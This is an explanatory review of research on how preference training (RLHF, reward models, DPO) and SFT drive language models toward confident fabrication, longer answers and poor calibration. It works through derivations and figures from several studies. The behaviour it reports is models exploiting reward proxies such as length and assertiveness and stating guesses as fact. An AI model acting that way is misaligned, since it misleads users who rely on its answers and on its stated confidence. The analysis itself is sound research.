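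These results concern values and harm, where people may reasonably disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that labellers probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Factual questions, such as who won the Rosenblatt Award, are different because their answers do not depend on anyone's opinion.

Their argument still helps when a labeller has no idea who won. If the labeller picks at random between two equally fluent names, c is 0.5 and the comparison adds noise without favouring either name. Repeating the question would reveal the guessing. But a labeller who always trusts the more assertive answer would make the same choice every time, and that choice would pass a consistency test as a genuine preference. Such tests can therefore remove random guesses while leaving the more harmful bias in the data.

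### The case made in *The Polite Liar*

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) makes a stronger claim against RLHF than any of these experimental papers. DeVilling argues that the method's structure leads models to fabricate confidently, because labellers reward fluent, complete answers and penalise "I don't know". Like Liang and colleagues, he uses Frankfurt's concept of bullshit, but he applies it to the training process, where he says "truth carries no gradient".

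The argument depends on the empirical claim that labellers often choose a confident but slightly wrong answer over a hedged but accurate one. DeVilling's source is a 2020 study by Stiennon and colleagues, in which people compared summaries. Summaries are a poor test of the claim because the writer has the source text and seldom needs to hedge.

DeVilling's other examples also do not show that human feedback causes hallucination. GPT-4 gave false answers on TruthfulQA, and specialised legal tools hallucinated on more than 17% of queries, but error rates in finished products do not show which training stage caused the errors. In a study by Ayers and colleagues, evaluators preferred a chatbot's replies to patients over physicians' replies. DeVilling quotes their statement that they did not separately evaluate accuracy, so the chatbot's replies could have been at least as accurate as the physicians'.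 He also prints an exchange in which a chatbot invents the current time in Tokyo, but the exchange does not show what caused the error.

Other studies better support part of the thesis. In Hosking and colleagues' regression, refusals lowered quality scores more than any other fault, and in Zhou and colleagues' data, hedged answers lost slightly more often. But factual errors also lowered those quality scores, and OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to reward admissions of uncertainty. Truth affects the reward when labellers notice a falsehood and mark it down. The experiments suggest that labellers often fail to do this, especially when the falsehood is confidently worded, but not that they always fail.

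### Two faults with different remedies

Giving labellers more time, shorter answers or sources to check against would help them catch errors more than adding labellers would. Hosking and colleagues suggest combining several annotators' judgements, and training and paying annotators better. Combining judgements removes mistakes that differ from person to person, but many people make the same mistake about assertive answers. Training and pay also have limits. Wen and colleagues trained and screened their participants and paid them more for correct judgements, but most still judged the model's answers less accurately after RLHF.

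If labellers notice errors but give them little weight, changing the task may be enough to fix this. Hosking and colleagues found that people's overall scores depended more on errors when they had just checked for them. But this doesn't reveal the errors that labellers miss.

Zhou and colleagues propose countering the bias against hedging by warning annotators about it and by adding to the data more answers that express uncertainty. They also consider swapping the labels on existing comparisons, but caution that this could introduce new biases.

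Correcting only labellers' dislike of hedging, or only their inability to check facts, can create a new problem. Labellers who reward humility but can't check facts won't know whether a hedge is justified, so the model may learn to hedge even obvious answers, as InstructGPT did when asked what happens when a cannonball is fired at a pumpkin. Labellers who have sources but still dislike hedging will choose a lucky guess stated as fact over an honest "probably", because the source confirms the guess. If enough guesses are right, the model learns to state them all as facts.

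## How reward models and optimisation amplify labellers' errors

Labellers who choose a false answer only slightly more often than a true one can still produce a model that gives the false answer almost every time. This happens because preference training turns their majority into a difference in reward, then moves probability towards the answer with the higher reward until the KL penalty outweighs the gain.

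### From 60% of comparisons to 93.5% of answers

PPO's objective, the reward minus a KL penalty with weight β, has an exact solution. The model that maximises it gives answer y to prompt x with probability

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model, usually the SFT model, and Z(x) is the normalising factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response's new probability is proportional to its probability under π_ref times exp(r/β).

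The formula follows from how the objective changes when a little probability moves from one answer to another. Adding probability to answer y changes the objective at the rate r − β log(π/π_ref) − β. If this rate were higher for one answer than for another, moving probability to the answer with the higher rate would improve the objective. At the optimum, the rate must therefore be the same for every answer to a prompt. Since β is constant, r − β log(π/π_ref) must also be the same, and solving for π gives the formula.

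With only two answers, Z cancels out, and training multiplies the odds of one against the other by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards.

Suppose labellers compare a confident falsehood with a hedged truth and choose the falsehood 60% of the time. A reward model that fits their choices exactly scores the falsehood ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405 higher than the truth. Suppose also that the SFT model gives the falsehood 20% of the time and the truth 80%, so the odds of the falsehood are 0.25. With β = 1, training multiplies these odds by 1.5, and the falsehood's share rises to about 27%. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 58 (1.5 to the tenth power), and the share rises to about 93.5%.

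| Comparisons that the falsehood wins | Its final share, β = 1 | Its final share, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14% | 0.4% |
| 47% | 18% | 7% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 53% | 22% | 45% |
| 60% | 27% | 93.5% |

Optimisation amplifies a preference for the truth just as strongly. If labellers prefer the truth 60% of the time, the falsehood nearly disappears at β = 0.1. Labellers therefore don't need to be very accurate, but they do need to prefer the truth more than half the time. The rough estimate from Hosking's and Zhou's data was that labellers would choose a confident falsehood over a hedged truth 47% to 50% of the time, which is close to where a change of a few points most affects the model's answers.

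This case is idealised. A real model chooses among countless wordings, not two. A real reward model learns from limited data and doesn't reproduce the labellers' odds exactly, and developers usually stop training before the model reaches the optimum. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. If the scores were twice as far apart, β would have to be twice as large to give the same result. The 93.5% figure illustrates how strongly the objective can amplify labellers' errors and is not a forecast for any chatbot.

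DPO has the same optimum. Solving the formula for the reward r gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt, and DPO uses this expression in place of a reward model's score.

### A slight preference for longer answers

Response length is one case where researchers have measured a small bias growing. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets, then ran PPO on versions of Llama-7B that had already been through SFT. For WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. The preferences in Stack came from users' votes on technical answers. For RLCD, a language model was instructed to write both better and worse replies.

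| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

To calculate the last row, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length, in bands of 20 tokens, and measured how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT it hardly rose, so PPO had raised the reward almost entirely by making answers longer. The 2% is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after PPO had similar lengths, but the figure was still only 15% with a stronger KL penalty. The Stack model's answers were already close to the length limit, so PPO had less room to lengthen them.

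Labellers who compared answers in the WebGPT dataset chose the longer one only 55.7% of the time, yet training more than doubled the length of the model's answers. Much of the amplification happened in the reward model. It learned little from most comparisons and gave the two answers similar scores. When the scores differed widely, the longer answer usually had the higher one, even if labellers had preferred the shorter. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a small set of easy examples, in which the longer answer was better, had too much influence on the reward model.

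They then replaced the reward model with a simple formula that gave the highest reward to answers of a chosen length. Against the SFT model's answers, the resulting model won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, while ordinary PPO won 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges were language models, which may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave longer texts than the length reward did (141 tokens compared with 118) but won only 48% of the time.

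Tripling the weight of the KL penalty, from 0.04 to 0.12, made WebGPT answers shorter, as the closed-form solution predicts. Their average length fell from 230 tokens to 120, but they lost 55% of their comparisons with answers from ordinary PPO. On Stack, balancing the preference data by length produced answers that were shorter than the SFT model's and still beat ordinary PPO's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the same step left a reward model that was little better than chance, agreeing with labellers 52.6% of the time.

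These experiments measured length and preference but not factual errors.

### What FLAME found at both stages

In *FLAME*, Sheng-Chieh Lin and colleagues (2024) counted the true and false claims in models' answers. They concluded that SFT encourages hallucination because human-written answers contain facts that are new to the model, and that preference training also encourages it because the usual reward favours long, detailed answers.

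They began with a small test on biographies, using Llama 2 7B. With access to retrieved documents, the base model wrote much more accurate biographies than it did alone. It would seem sensible to train on those better texts, so they tried this with both SFT and DPO:

| Model | FActScore | True facts per biography | False facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model with retrieved documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
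| SFT on the base model's own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on the biographies written with retrieval | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, choosing the most factual of the model's own biographies | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, preferring retrieval biographies to the model's own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The last row is the most surprising because training on these preferences added about 11 false facts per biography compared with SFT on the same retrieval texts, even though the preferred biographies were more accurate on average than the rejected ones. A careful fact-checker would have chosen most of the preferred biographies too, so labellers' mistakes are not the only way preference training can produce falsehoods. Lin and colleagues' explanation is that the model learns to write the kind of detail that retrieval supplied, without having the documents. This is the same mismatch that Schulman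 described for imitation.

Their main experiment used Llama 2 70B and a wide range of instructions. They first trained the model on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. The resulting SFT model scored its own answers for how well they followed instructions, and they used DPO to train it on those scores. Since no people labelled these preferences, the experiment tests the effect of this kind of reward, not how labellers judge facts.

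Much of the drop in factual accuracy came from the SFT stage. The base model, given five example biographies in its prompt, had a FActScore of 53.1 and wrote 13.5 false facts per biography. After SFT, the score fell to 44.7 and the number of false facts about doubled, to 26.8. The table gives FActScores for later models, with the number of false facts per answer in brackets. The win rates are based on GPT-4 Turbo's judgments.

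| Training | Wins against standard DPO | Biographies | Fact-based AlpacaEval instructions | FAVA, a mixed set of factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 27.1% | 44.7 (26.8) | 38.6 (29.0) | 54.4 (25.8) |
| SFT, standard DPO | 50.0% | 42.3 (35.0) | 41.6 (34.6) | 52.9 (26.8) |
| SFT, DPO for factuality only | 40.8% | 47.1 (23.9) | 48.2 (19.0) | 57.9 (15.9) |
| FLAME at both stages | 51.2% | 47.9 (28.5) | 48.7 (25.5) | 58.9 (22.2) |

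Standard DPO lowered precision on two tests and raised it on the third, but the number of false facts rose on all three. Longer answers account for much of this increase. Biographies became 22% longer and contained 31% more false facts. Answers to the AlpacaEval instructions became 64% longer but contained only 19% more false facts, so they had fewer errors for their length. For example, when asked for famous actors who had started their careers on Broadway, the SFT model listed names, while the models after DPO added details about each actor.

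FLAME's remedy changes both the SFT and DPO stages for instructions that need a factual answer. The SFT model identifies these instructions. The SFT stage replaces their human-written answers with ones written by the base model, so that training introduces fewer unfamiliar facts. Other instructions, such as a request for a story about a pig on the moon, keep their human-written answers. For the factual instructions, the DPO stage adds preference pairs to the ordinary ones. A second reward model scores each answer's factual precision by checking its claims against retrieved documents. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, unless the two differ too much in how well they follow the instruction.

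With both changes, the biography score was 5.6 points higher than after standard training, and the model still won about half its comparisons. DPO for factuality alone produced the fewest false facts in the table, but its answers were preferred less often. Most of the improvement on biographies came from the new SFT stage, which raised the score by 4 points, to 46.3, when combined with standard DPO.

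Even with the remedy, preference training raised the number of false facts per biography, from 19.5 after the new SFT stage to 28.5 after the new DPO stage. The FLAME model did handle obscure people better than the standard model. When asked about the actress Marianne McAndrew, the standard model wrote a detailed account with many errors, while the FLAME model wrote a shorter account.

The experiment also includes Llama-2-Chat 70B, which Meta trained on its own data. It beat the standard DPO model in 66% of comparisons but wrote 43.6 false facts per biography, more than any other 70B model tested. A commercial chat model can therefore be both preferred and inaccurate, though the experiment doesn't show which of Meta's training stages was responsible.

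### Rewards for sounding sure

Reward models can also favour confidence in cases that labellers never judged. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line stating a confidence score from 0 to 10 to pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, which was drawn from 7 to 10 for one copy and from 0 to 3 for the other.

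The reward models consistently scored the copy with higher confidence above the other, whether the answer was good or bad. When the better answer had a low confidence score and the worse one a high score, the models picked the worse answer much more often than before. This happened with both ArmoRM, a reward model for PPO, and a Tülu 2 model trained with DPO, whose implicit reward is β log(π/π_ref).

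Ordinary preference data rarely contain numerical confidence scores, so these models can't simply have copied labellers' choices between a 9 and a 2. They must have generalised from something else they had learned, perhaps a link between confident wording and good answers. Even if that link held in most training pairs, it could still lead a model to reward a confident mistake. But the test used an artificial line of text, so the bias may be weaker for confidence expressed in ordinary sentences.

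Leng and colleagues also compared models before and after PPO or DPO. On multiple-choice questions, the SFT models stated a range of confidence levels, while the preference-trained models mostly chose the top of the scale. This did not always make calibration worse. Leng and colleagues write that PPO degraded calibration, but calibration error rose in six of their twelve comparisons and fell in the other six. The comparisons covered two models and two ways of prompting on GSM8K, SciQ and CommonsenseQA, which test maths, science and everyday reasoning.

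A model's calibration error can fall even as its confidence rises, if its accuracy rises more. When Llama 3 8B reasoned step by step on GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 55% to 74% after PPO, and its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Adding the error to the accuracy suggests that its average stated confidence rose from about 98% to almost 100%. Its calibration improved because it got more answers right, rather than because it became less confident in its wrong answers.

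They tried two corrections. One retrains the reward model to favour high confidence on the preferred answer in a pair and low confidence on the rejected one. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during PPO:

r = r̂ + 2 × (r̂ − Δ) × (s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, Δ is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 point above average gains a point if the model states full confidence and loses a point if it states zero confidence. An answer below average loses points for full confidence and gains them for zero confidence.

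Both corrections usually reduced calibration error. On CommonsenseQA, when Llama 3 8B answered directly, the error fell from 0.17 with ordinary PPO to 0.12 with the retrained reward model and 0.05 with the adjusted score, while accuracy stayed at about 76% or 77%. Neither method needs anyone to check facts, which saves money but limits the errors they can correct. If the reward model overrates a convincing falsehood, the adjusted score gives the model extra reward for being confident in it.

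### When training one answer changes another

The closed-form solution assumes that training can set each answer's probability separately. In a neural network, the same weights produce all the answers, so an update meant for one changes others. Ren and Sutherland (2024) analysed these side effects in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*.

One of them may cause hallucination directly. After fine-tuning, a model might answer question A with a phrase or fact it learned as the answer to question B. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* presents this as a hypothetical explanation of some hallucinations. The explanation fits the leakage of new facts that Sun and colleagues found.

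The other side effect is that running DPO for too long on stored answers can make even the preferred answers less probable. Ren and Sutherland call this the "squeezing effect".

A small example shows how it can happen. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer 90% of the time, the answer that labellers preferred 5%, another answer 4% and the rejected one 1%. A single training step of size 1, applied to the scores behind these probabilities, pushes down only the rejected answer:

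| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model's favourite | 90% | 95.8% |
| Preferred by labellers | 5% | 2.3% |
| Another answer | 4% | 1.8% |
| Rejected by labellers | 1% | 0.2% |

The step raises each remaining answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable one gains the most and takes probability from the rest. DPO also pushes the preferred answer up, and in this simple example an equal push would more than make up for the probability that answer loses. But real answers are sequences of tokens, and once the preferred and rejected texts diverge, the two pushes apply in different contexts and don't necessarily cancel.

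The model's most likely answer may be one that no labeller saw. If that answer is true, squeezing could make the model more reliable on that question. If it is a common misconception or a plausible guess, the model would repeat it more often. Unlike the 60% case, this can happen without biased labellers or a faulty reward model.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also traces the squeezing effect to the updates that make rejected answers less likely. It finds that these updates grow fastest in directions where the loss curves most steeply, and proposes a training method that limits this curvature. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the framework to GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that trains on new answers from the model at every iteration, and defines a score for finding harmful tokens before an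 update. Such methods could make preference training more stable, but they don't correct mistaken labels.

### A model that cannot separate fluency from truth

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) go further than any of these studies, arguing that hallucination can be a stable, rational outcome of training even when the reward favours the truth. They use a formal model from economics in which an agent learns from experience but can't represent the world correctly.

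The agent has two options, a fluent falsehood and a truthful answer. The falsehood wins approval with probability p_F and the truth with probability p_T. An agent that learned these two numbers separately would tell the truth whenever p_T was higher. Xu and colleagues assume instead that it has a single belief, θ. It expects approval with probability θ for the falsehood and 1 − θ for the truth, so it can't conceive of both being popular. The value of θ that best fits its experience is

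θ = q × p_F + (1 − q) × (1 − p_T)

where q is the share of falsehoods among its own answers. The agent chooses the falsehood if θ is above 0.5.

Suppose labellers approve 60% of falsehoods and 80% of truthful answers. An agent that always gives the falsehood reaches θ = 0.6 and keeps giving it, while one that always tells the truth reaches θ = 0.2 and keeps telling the truth. The tipping point is q = 0.75, so the agent's final behaviour depends on its starting point. If labellers approve each option less than half the time, the agent keeps switching between them. Truth is the only stable outcome when labellers approve truthful answers more than half the time (p_T > 0.5) and falsehoods less than half the time (p_F < 0.5). Xu and colleagues therefore conclude that making truth more rewarding than falsehood isn't enough, and that training must also make falsehood unrewarding.

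The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it depends almost entirely on the one about θ, which fits RLHF poorly. In RLHF, labellers compare answers. If they compare these two and always choose one, p_F and p_T must add up to 1. The agent's belief can then represent the situation correctly, and the trap disappears, because p_T is higher than p_F exactly when p_T is above 0.5 and p_F is below 0.5.

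PPO doesn't require a belief of this kind either. It raises the probability of answers that score better than expected, so if a model sometimes tries both options, training can favour the truthful one when it scores higher. In the closed-form solution, any reward advantage for the truthful answer raises its probability relative to the alternative, whatever the absolute scores are. Training could still fail if the model never wrote the truthful answer, but the cause would be a lack of exploration, not confusion between fluency and accuracy. The formal model also leaves out the reference model and the KL penalty.

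Xu and colleagues derived the result for sycophancy, then applied it to hallucination by renaming the two options. They acknowledge that this second part contains no new theorem. They tested the theory on six language models, including Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-5 Nano, in a sycophancy task where users' questions contained factual errors. Each model made 50 choices in a row and could see the results of its last ten. The researchers varied how often each option was rewarded, and the choices broadly followed the predicted pattern. Models switched often when both options were rarely rewarded, and different runs settled on different options when both were often rewarded.

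A much simpler rule of repeating rewarded choices and changing unrewarded ones would produce a similar pattern. The models also learned only within the prompt, with no updates to their weights, so the experiment shows how language models respond to a short history of rewards but not whether RLHF trains them into the same trap.

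## What RLHF does to confidence and to saying "I don't know"

Training can change what a model has learned, how confident it sounds, or whether it answers, without changing the other two. For example, a model that names the wrong winner of the Rosenblatt Award may have learned nothing about the award and give each of twenty engineers a small probability. It may also have a fair idea of the winner but state a 40% guess as fact, or answer when it could have declined.

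Confidence can mean two things. Computed confidence is the probability the model assigns to an answer, which researchers read from its output probabilities or estimate by asking it the same question many times. Stated confidence is the certainty written in the answer, as a percentage or a phrase such as "almost certain".

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 became more truthful but less well calibrated after RLHF. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but the RLHF model did much better. It correctly chose "Yes, you can teach an old dog new tricks", but when asked the surname of an actor's son called Elvis who sang and played guitar, it chose Presley instead of Perkins. OpenAI did not check whether TruthfulQA questions had got into the RLHF data,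 so memorisation could explain part of the gain.

OpenAI tested calibration on a subset of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. It grouped the answer options, A to D, by the probability the model gave them and checked how often the options in each group were right. The base model's probabilities closely matched these frequencies, but the match was much worse after post-training.

GPT-4 did not lose knowledge during RLHF. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of human exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. Calibration can get worse while accuracy stays the same if training only makes the model more confident in the answers it already favours. Suppose a model puts 70% on its favourite option in each of 100 questions, and 70 of the favourites are right. If training raises the 70% to 95% without changing the favourites, the model still gets 70 right, but its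 confidence is 25 points too high. Someone who always takes the favourite sees no new errors, but the model's confidence no longer warns them that 30 of the answers are wrong.

The two findings were measured on different questions, so they do not show that GPT-4 became overconfident about the misconceptions it had stopped repeating. Both also compare GPT-4 with its base model, not with an SFT model. Computed confidence is a poor guide to how confident a model sounds, since OpenAI also warns that RLHF can make a model hedge excessively.

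### Undoing the change with one number

A year earlier, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had reported a similar loss at Anthropic and a simple way to reverse most of it. Their base models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Models that had been through RLHF looked badly miscalibrated. Kadavath and colleagues then raised the temperature, a setting that flattens the output probabilities:

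q_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

Here p_i is the model's probability for option i, q_i is the adjusted probability, and T is the temperature. A single temperature, T = 2.5, largely fixed calibration on three tests.

The closed-form solution for preference training suggests why raising the temperature can undo training's effect on confidence. Suppose the reward for an answer is proportional to its log-probability under the reference model, so that r = k log π_ref. The trained model's probabilities are then proportional to π_ref^(1 + k/β). If k/β is 1.5, training raises every probability to the power 2.5 and rescales, and a temperature of 2.5 exactly undoes it. Four options at 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% would become about 92%, 6%, 1% and 1% after training, and the temperature would return them to their original values.

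But temperature never changes the order of the options. Preference training raised the falsehood in the earlier example from 20% to 93.5%, and no temperature would bring it below 50%, because the reward had favoured the falsehood itself and not simply the likeliest answer. Kadavath and colleagues call their test a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature cannot repair. Later work suggests that a single temperature is often too crude. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, predict a separate temperature for each token, because the shift after RLHF varies, and report 10% to 50% better calibration than earlier methods.

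Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether base models can judge if their own answers are right. They asked a model to answer a question and then give the probability that its answer was true. Answers that the 52-billion-parameter model rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers overall. They then trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. These predictions can be measured by AUROC, the chance that a question the model can answer gets a higher score than one it can't, where 0.5 is guesswork. After training on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia but only 0.61 on a story-completion test. Training on several kinds of task, including story completion, raised the story-completion figure to 0.85. A model taught to say "I don't know" only on trivia may therefore not say it at the right times on other tasks.

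One of their results suggests that RLHF may not be the only reason models avoid saying "I don't know". When they replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest base model chose that option too rarely. "None of the above" is not the same as "I don't know", but here too a model favored specific answers, and it had not been trained with RLHF.

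### Asking the model for a percentage

Users of a chatbot rarely see its output probabilities, so Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested in *Just Ask for Calibration* whether chat models could state how sure they were. They first confirmed that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama 2 70B's output probabilities. They then gave five finished chat models 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science questions from SciQ and all 817 from TruthfulQA.

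They compared the methods by expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, one groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more. If a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 right, and gives 40 at 50% and gets 20 right, the gaps are 15 points and 0, and the ECE is 0.09. (Studies differ in how they form the groups and weigh the gaps, so their ECE values are not directly comparable.)

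The left figure in each table cell is the ECE when confidence is the share of ten sampled replies that gave the most common answer. The right figure is the ECE when confidence is the probability the model states with a single guess.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.140, 0.068 | 0.256, 0.234 | 0.451, 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078, 0.024 | 0.219, 0.201 | 0.445, 0.350 |
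| Claude 1 | 0.074, 0.049 | 0.216, 0.265 | 0.432, 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089, 0.072 | 0.181, 0.204 | 0.409, 0.345 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151, 0.071 | 0.266, 0.196 | 0.405, 0.386 |

The stated number was better calibrated in 12 of the 15 comparisons. Calibration improved further on SciQ and TruthfulQA when the model had to list four guesses with a probability for each, which lowered GPT-4's calibration error to 0.056 and 0.198, respectively. Having the model write out its reasoning first did not help. Phrases such as "likely", which Tian and colleagues converted to percentages using a survey of 123 people, worked about as well as numbers in some cases and worse in others.

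So a model whose sampled answers look overconfident may still be able to report its uncertainty when asked. On TruthfulQA, however, the calibration errors stayed large, so the models remained sure of popular misconceptions. A low ECE is also weak evidence that a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Tian and colleagues point out that a system that guesses at random on yes/no questions and always claims 50% confidence has a perfect ECE. They therefore also measured each model's accuracy when it answers only the questions it is most confident about, averaged over every possible cut-off. On TriviaQA this score fell from 0.915 to 0.839 for Claude 1 and from 0.865 to 0.793 for Llama-2-70B-Chat when stated confidence replaced sampling. In those two models, stated confidence was better calibrated but less useful for deciding when to abstain, which depends on ranking answers by confidence.

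Being able to state its confidence as a percentage on request also doesn't change how a model writes ordinary prose. In their study of hedging, Zhou and colleagues found that models used phrases of certainty more often than phrases of doubt, even at the maximum temperature. This phrasing has its own cause in the reward, since an open reward model they tested scored plain answers at 4.0 on average and hedged ones at −1.9.

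### Measurements from 2026

Newer studies compare the training stages more closely but disagree about which one causes the problem. *The Alignment Paradox* counted confident errors in Tülu 3 and found 63 in the base model (0.28% of answers) and 258 after SFT (1.16%), before any preference training. DPO and reinforcement learning then increased the count by up to 13.7 times in the model families tested. Answers stayed at about three tokens throughout, so length cannot explain the rise. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) likewise cites earlier work that named instruction tuning and synthetic data as the main sources of miscalibration.

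*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found nearly the opposite when it trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct separately with SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO on the same seven tasks. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.034 after SFT and 0.135 after reinforcement learning, and DPO showed much the same pattern as reinforcement learning. The AUROC, here the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, was 0.879 after SFT and 0.809 after reinforcement learning.

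The training data probably explain much of this conflict. For open questions, the SFT examples in *Know When You're Wrong* were the model's own correct answers, along with exercises in judging whether an answer was right, and such examples contain few facts that are new to the model. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, and more of it lowered the ECE slightly because accuracy rose closer to the model's confidence, which was already too high. The experiment shows that SFT can repair calibration after reinforcement learning, but it is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning damaged calibration in the first place. The reinforcement learning also rewarded correct answers rather than answers people liked.

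The result also depends on when confidence is measured. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared models that reason step by step before answering. The model trained by reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it started to reason, but after it finished, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the other models' confidence did. A user deciding whether to ask a question would therefore rank the models differently from a user deciding whether to believe the answer.

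Part of the overconfidence may come from the chat format. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. Kadavath and colleagues noticed in 2022 that models without any RLHF also tend to rate their own samples as more plausible, so this bias probably existed before instruction tuning.

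Reinforcement learning can damage or improve calibration, depending on how the reward treats confidence. Suppose a model states confidence s, gains s points if it is right and loses s if it is wrong. With a chance p of being right, it expects s(2p − 1) points, so it does best to claim certainty whenever p is above 0.5. Suppose instead it loses (1 − s)² points when right and s² when wrong. Its expected loss is then smallest at s = p, so it does best to state its actual chance of being right. Statisticians call the second kind of reward a proper scoring rule. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) used one to train Llama 2 7B to express confidence within long answers, and reinforcement learning improved calibration beyond what SFT achieved, at comparable or better accuracy. *CALIBER* (2026) applies calibration rewards both before and after a model reasons.

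### Why a calibrated base model must sometimes hallucinate

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that good calibration can require a base model to fabricate. They call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with probability z each have an average frequency of z in real text.

They consider arbitrary facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. No rule lets anyone work out such a fact if it is missing from the training data. With at least 99% probability over the training data,

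hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300 F/H − 7/√n

M is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n, the number of documents. C is the model's miscalibration, F is the number of true statements, and H is the number of plausible false ones.

Suppose there are a million documents with one fact each, and 200,000 of the facts appear only once, so M is 0.2. A result that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about 20% of the next facts drawn from the same source will be new. A model that predicts text well must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to statements absent from its training data. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. If there are a million falsehoods for every truth, the last two terms subtract only 0.0073, so a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates at least 19%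 of the time.

The proof assumes that the training data has no errors and at most one fact per document, and that the model generates text without a prompt. It also assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, though Kalai and Vempala relax this in other versions. Errors in real data would probably make models hallucinate more, but Kalai and Vempala concede that other features of real text, such as several facts in one document, might lower the minimum hallucination rate.

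The theorem does not apply to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. It also does not explain why models invent books and articles, since real ones usually appear many times on the web. Kalai and Vempala suspect that limited model capacity causes those errors. They also see no statistical reason why closed-domain errors must occur, because a checker could compare the answer with its source. The theorem therefore does not cover the errors in the InstructGPT chart.

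A model can avoid the minimum hallucination rate by being miscalibrated. If it only repeats facts from its training data, it gives no probability to unseen statements. In the example, its miscalibration is then about 0.2, and the minimum rate drops to zero. Post-training can therefore reduce both hallucination and calibration. Kalai and Vempala present the GPT-4 calibration chart as consistent with this, but note that it measures a different kind of calibration.

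However, a model can lose calibration without making fewer errors, for example by concentrating its probability on wrong answers. The theorem sets only a minimum error rate, which a model can far exceed. GPT-4's loss of calibration is therefore not evidence that it hallucinated less. Showing that would take a separate measurement, such as TruthfulQA. An assistant can be calibrated in the everyday sense and still make few errors if it answers only when it is 90% sure, gets 90% of those answers right, and otherwise says "I don't know".

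Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the theorem to models that receive questions and may decline. The proof turns a language model into a classifier that judges whether a statement is valid, by checking whether its probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. With |V| valid statements,

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

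where δ is another measure of miscalibration. The classifier faces an even mix of true statements and random errors. For birthdays that never appeared in the training data it can only toss a coin, so it misclassifies half. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so if δ is near zero, almost every such birthday that the model states will be wrong. Pretraining keeps δ small because, if it were not, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

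Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, because a program that used a list of answers and a calculator, and responded "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Something after pretraining must therefore explain why assistants still guess.

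### When guessing pays

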